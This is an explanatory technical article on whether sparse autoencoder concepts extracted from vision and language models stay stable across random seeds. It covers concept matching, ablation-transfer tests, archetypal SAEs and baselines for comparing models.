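If two models give different answers for 1% of the images, their accuracies can't differ by more than one percentage point. Knowing that two models are equally accurate tells us less about how similar their predictions are, especially when their accuracy is low. Two models with 76% accuracy could have an error inconsistency (the share of images that only one of them classifies correctly) anywhere from 0 to 48%, while at 98.5% accuracy the maximum is 3%.

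Two models can have similar accuracy and make similar predictions without having similar features. Mutlu's networks agreed on about 97% of the digits but still arranged them differently in feature space. Successfully stitching two models together doesn't show that their features are similar either, since it shows only that the model supplying the features has enough information for the other model's task.

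Similar features also don't guarantee similar predictions. Two models can have a high similarity score but differ in a faint feature that determines their predictions for some images. Even identical features can lead to different predictions if the final classifiers differ, as ALIGN's two classifiers did.

Different answers for the same image point to a difference in the two models' features or final layers. But a model that lacks a concept may still give the same answers as one that has it, so researchers have to test the concept's effect on the output to find out whether its absence matters.

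## When a concept changes between runs, did the model change or the extraction tool?

Either could have changed, and researchers usually can't tell which by comparing two models. A concept depends on both the vision model and the tool that splits the model's activations into directions, and each has its own seed. Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of two bird classifiers and finds a concept for hooked beaks in only one of them. The other classifier may not represent hooked beaks, or its SAE may have divided up the same information differently. Researchers can isolate the tool's contribution by freezing one model and retraining only the SAE. Many of the concepts still change.

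### How one model can give two sets of concepts

An SAE's seed affects its concepts because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) attributes the variation to the non-convex loss, which can have many separate low points. The starting weights affect which one training reaches. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) also shows theoretically that different training runs are likely to produce different concepts and coefficients.

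For example, suppose part of a layer's activations fills a plane, and two SAEs each represent it with three concepts. The first SAE's directions point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the second's to 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reproduce any point in the plane with at most two active concepts and no negative coefficients. An activation at 0 degrees needs one concept in the first SAE and two in the second, and the reverse is true at 60 degrees. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither SAE is better. But the closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is only 0.5.

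To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to pair up their concepts, because the order of concepts in an SAE is as arbitrary as the order of units in a layer. They usually compare the decoder directions, which are the directions that the SAE adds together to rebuild an activation. If each SAE has m concepts with directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ, one-to-one matching looks for the pairing π with the largest average cosine,

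(1/m) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i)).

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing, but it may separate two concepts that are each other's nearest neighbours. Suppose a beak concept in the first SAE has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two concepts in the second, and a feather concept has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two. Both are closest to the first candidate. Matching that candidate with the beak concept gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while matching it with the feather concept gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65, so the algorithm matches it with the feather concept. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found that most concepts were matched to their nearest neighbour.

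### What recurs in language models

The largest studies of SAE seeds use language models. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 concepts each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the initial weights. They matched concepts between the SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction (the weights that determine how strongly each concept responds). A concept counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each match. Only 42% of the concepts were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 concepts on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

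These percentages depend heavily on the SAE. On Pythia, SAEs with larger dictionaries or more concepts active at once shared a smaller proportion of their concepts. Training the SAEs for longer increased the overlap. SAEs that penalise large coefficients were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each input. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty found that over 90% of concepts recurred.

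A concept that doesn't recur can still be easy to interpret. One of the Pythia concepts responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its partner in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same concept.

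In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the concepts that disappear between runs by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 concepts, on one layer of GPT-2, another language model. For each concept, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of concepts recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The overlap is larger than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, perhaps because these SAEs had fewer concepts and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

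The unstable concepts had little effect on the reconstruction. Removing a set of stable concepts damaged it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable concepts are active.

The unstable directions rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable concepts accounted for much of the variation among another SAE's unstable concepts. The plane example is an extreme case, in which the two SAEs share no directions but span the same plane.

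To check that this mechanism can produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a concept for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded plane is enough to make concepts unstable, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable concept in GPT-2 has this cause.

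They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few concepts were stable there, so the recurrence in the trained model reflects something it learned. But concepts from the random model could score highly on the automatic test of their descriptions.

### Removing the same concept twice from a vision model

Matching directions shows whether two SAEs contain similar vectors, but not whether one concept can replace the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested whether matched concepts are interchangeable, using two frozen vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The study had three settings, each with five SAEs that differed only in their seed. Li sampled 128 concepts from every SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm to match each one with a concept in each of the other four, which gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

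The test of a pair has three steps:

1. Subtract the first concept's contribution (its coefficient times its direction) from every token in the layer, run the remaining layers and record the change δ in the model's output.
2. Start again from the intact model and remove the matched concept instead, using the second SAE's own coefficients. Call this change δ′.
3. Compute the output error Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², where both sums run over the test images.

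The pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a matched concept whose removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and measured the output errors on 500 others:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
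| Concepts per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active concepts per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Concepts that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |

Chance doesn't explain the passing pairs. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions and learned only its other weights. Li also kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled concepts, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. When the second SAE was trained on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed.

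The percentages depend on the bound. In DINOv2, 7.5% of pairs in layer 6 and 61% in layer 11 pass a stricter bound of 0.1. With a looser bound of 0.5, the shares rise to 16% and 75%. Testing on another 500 photographs barely changed the counts.

The difference between layers 6 and 11 in the table is partly due to the extraction tool, so it doesn't show that concepts in layer 11 are simply more real. The layer-11 SAEs had half as many concepts, and far fewer were active at once. In a preliminary setting that Li used to develop the test, the SAEs for DINOv2's layer 11 had 6,144 concepts, and 41% of pairs passed. Moving from layer 6 to layer 11 therefore raised the share from 12% to 41%, and halving the dictionary raised it to 70%. The second increase comes entirely from the tool, because the model and the layer stayed the same. It also agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries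 are more stable.

The training set was also small. DINOv2's SAEs were trained on 4,000 photographs of 257 tokens each, or about a million distinct tokens, and each token was used roughly 80 times. More varied training data might produce more stable concepts, but Li didn't vary the number of photographs.

One concept in the first SAE might be split into several in the second, like the dogs' ears and snouts in the earlier example. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's concepts, with the weights fitted on separate images. The number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 in DINOv2's layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in its layer 11. Splits that fixed weights can recombine therefore explain few of the failures.

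This result is compatible with the finding about recurring subspaces, because two SAEs can cover the same subspace without allowing the same edits. In the plane example, an activation at 60 degrees is partly made up of the first SAE's concept at 0 degrees. The second SAE represents the same activation with its 60-degree concept alone, so no fixed weighting of its contributions can isolate the part at 0 degrees. Removing a whole group of related concepts from each SAE would more directly test whether subspaces recur in vision models.

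### Why similar directions are not enough

Two concepts can have the same direction but respond to different parts of the images. For example, one might be active on a blue jay's tail and the other on its wing, so removing them would change different tokens. Li measured this difference with the layer error, which compares the two concepts' contributions before the later layers process them.

Let z and z′ be the lists of the two concepts' coefficients over all tokens, and let d and d′ be their directions, each of length 1. The layer error is the squared difference between the contributions, divided by the squared size of the first:

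Σ‖z′d′ − zd‖² / Σ‖zd‖².

Multiplying out the numerator gives Σz′² + Σz² − 2(d · d′)Σzz′. After dividing by Σz², the error becomes

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the lists of coefficients, and r is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. The error is 0 only if all three equal 1. If the directions are almost identical (c = 0.95) and the coefficients are equally large (r = 1) but overlap imperfectly (ρ = 0.7), the error is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, far above the bound. Raising ρ to 0.95 reduces it to about 0.2.

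The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is also lenient under this formula. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². Two concepts with c = 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if their coefficients match perfectly. To get the error down to 0.25, cρ has to be at least 0.87.

To confirm that direction alone isn't enough, Li copied each SAE and shuffled the copy's encoder weights among its concepts. Each copied concept kept its decoder direction, so its cosine with the original was 1, but it responded to different tokens. None of the 640 pairs passed. Among the real pairs in DINOv2's layer 6, 512 had both decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, and 208 of these failed.

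The layer error wrongly predicted the full test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines made 57 to 86 errors, even though it required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on a new sample of concepts. In DINOv2's layer 6, it adds about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 for the full test. However, later layers can still magnify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on photographs that weren't used to select it.

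Li couldn't determine whether two concepts that pass the test also mean the same thing to a person. Li planned to name concepts after the labelled objects in the photographs, but more than nine in ten matched no object well enough to get a name. The test therefore shows only that two concepts do nearly the same thing in the model.

### Can constraints make the concepts stable?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to prevent the instability by restricting an SAE's directions. An ordinary SAE's directions can point anywhere in activation space, but each direction in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), a direction could be 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5), but not (3, 3). The set of all possible averages is the convex hull of the data.

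Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarised them with k-means, which groups similar activations and finds the centre of each group. They put 32,000 centres in a matrix C and learned the directions

D = WC + Λ,

where W holds the weights and Λ allows a small deviation from the convex hull.

They then trained each type of SAE four times on the same unchanged vision models, changing only the seed. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs. On DINOv2, the score was 0.542 for a TopK SAE and 0.927 for the archetypal version, and both reconstructed about 89% of the variance in the activations. Semi-NMF was about as stable as the archetypal SAE, at 0.925, but reconstructed only 67%.

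Fel and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. But the score is an average, so it would also be 0.5 if every concept had a partner with a cosine of 0.5, as in the plane example. Reporting the whole distribution of cosines would distinguish the two cases.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the improvement comes from the starting point, not the constraint. In the published method, every archetypal SAE starts with its directions exactly at the k-means centres, which are the same in each run, so the directions agree perfectly before training begins. The ordinary SAEs started from different random directions, so they had to converge during training to get a high score.

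To separate the two explanations, they switched off the constraint but kept the shared start, and also gave the shared start to an ordinary TopK SAE. They used DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits, and the activations of Pythia-160M. The scores are average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) after matching, so lower values mean greater stability:

| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
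|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | shared centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Archetypal, constraint off | shared centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary TopK | shared centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With a shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. The last two rows are identical because switching off the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into an ordinary one, so they count as one result. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts. The distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while the distance between ordinary SAEs fell to 0.17. The constraint seemed to slow convergence, although this evidence comes only from a language model.

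Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the stability score, because a large constant offset in the activations can raise the cosine between directions near the data. Such an offset can also raise the cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning. The k-means centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.298 with each other, and centring the activations reduced it to about zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a preprocessing step that would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung didn't find this step in the public code.

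The offset alone probably doesn't explain a score of 0.927, because 0.298 is far lower, even allowing for matching, which selects the most similar pairs. The shared start is the stronger objection, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from the constraint in other settings, since Brzozowski and Chung tested one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training options. It also doesn't affect other possible advantages of archetypal SAEs, such as keeping concepts close to real activations.

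Other proposed remedies change how the SAE computes its coefficients. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input and reports more consistent concepts and coefficients across seeds in vision and language models. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung tie each concept's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which removes some of the freedom that lets training runs diverge. Nelson and colleagues also report that small changes to a TopK SAE's architecture and training improve stability.

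### The baseline that a comparison of models needs

To attribute a changed concept to the model, a researcher needs to know how often concepts change when the model stays the same. They can measure this by running the extraction tool on one model several times with different seeds, then comparing the resulting sets of concepts using the same score they use to compare two models.

Suppose 60% of the concepts from classifier A have a counterpart among those from classifier B. If a second SAE trained on A recovers only 62% of A's original concepts, switching to classifier B lowered the match rate by just two percentage points. If it recovers 95%, the drop is 35 points, and the classifiers probably do differ. The 60% score alone therefore isn't enough to judge how different the models are.

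The baseline should compare coefficients on the same patches rather than cosines between directions, because two models trained separately don't share axes. Each model also needs its own baseline, because extraction may be much less stable on one than on the other. In Li's study, pairs passed more than three times as often in SigLIP's layer 11 as in DINOv2's layer 6, although the SAEs had the same number of concepts.

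The tool's initial weights must differ between extractions. If they were the same, the baseline would show almost perfect agreement, and variation caused by the tool would look like a difference between models. Using one SAE seed for several sets of activations can cause the opposite error, making their concepts look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models had used a single seed throughout. They suspect that the shared seed helped another team match concepts between neighbouring layers.

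Several studies of vision models, including Fel and colleagues' repeated runs and Li's pairs, measure re-extraction but don't use it as a baseline for comparing models. *FaCT* (2025) also measures it in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. SAEs trained on the same layer with different numbers of active concepts had stability scores of 0.76 in a middle block and 0.70 in the last one. These runs changed the tool's settings, so they don't isolate the effect of its seed.

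Vielhaben and colleagues came closest to the full control by clustering the same model's activations twice. In late layers, most models reached an alignment of about 0.84 with themselves, so that value, rather than 1, should be the baseline for alignment between two different models.

The same-model score that Kondapaneni and colleagues report for RSVC doesn't show whether a second extraction would find the same concepts, because it tests only the regression. A dictionary shared by all the models, as in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, still depends on the random seed used to train it.

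RSVC is less affected by this problem than a method that matches two dictionaries, because an unlucky extraction from the second model doesn't affect its regression and so can't make a concept seem missing. An unlucky extraction from the first model can still change which ten concepts RSVC tests. Semi-NMF, which RSVC uses for transformers, was stable in Fel and colleagues' experiments. However, they extracted 2,000 concepts from all of ImageNet, while RSVC extracts ten from the patches of one class.

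Variation from the extraction tool also matters more for some conclusions than for others. The RSVC score is 0.80 for the DINO and MAE bird classifiers and 0.89 for the two DINO classifiers. Both scores include any variation the extraction adds, so that variation could explain the gap between them only if extraction worked less consistently on MAE. Without a re-extraction baseline, however, we can't tell how much of the shortfall from 1 to 0.89 comes from the fine-tuning seed.

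A small version of the control would train three SAEs on each of two classifiers. In six of the 15 possible pairs of dictionaries, both dictionaries would come from the same classifier, and in the other nine they would come from different classifiers. Researchers could also score each concept separately. If hooked beaks appeared in all three dictionaries from one classifier and in none from the other, the SAE would be an unlikely cause of the difference. If they appeared in one of the three dictionaries from each classifier, there would be no reason to think the classifiers differed.
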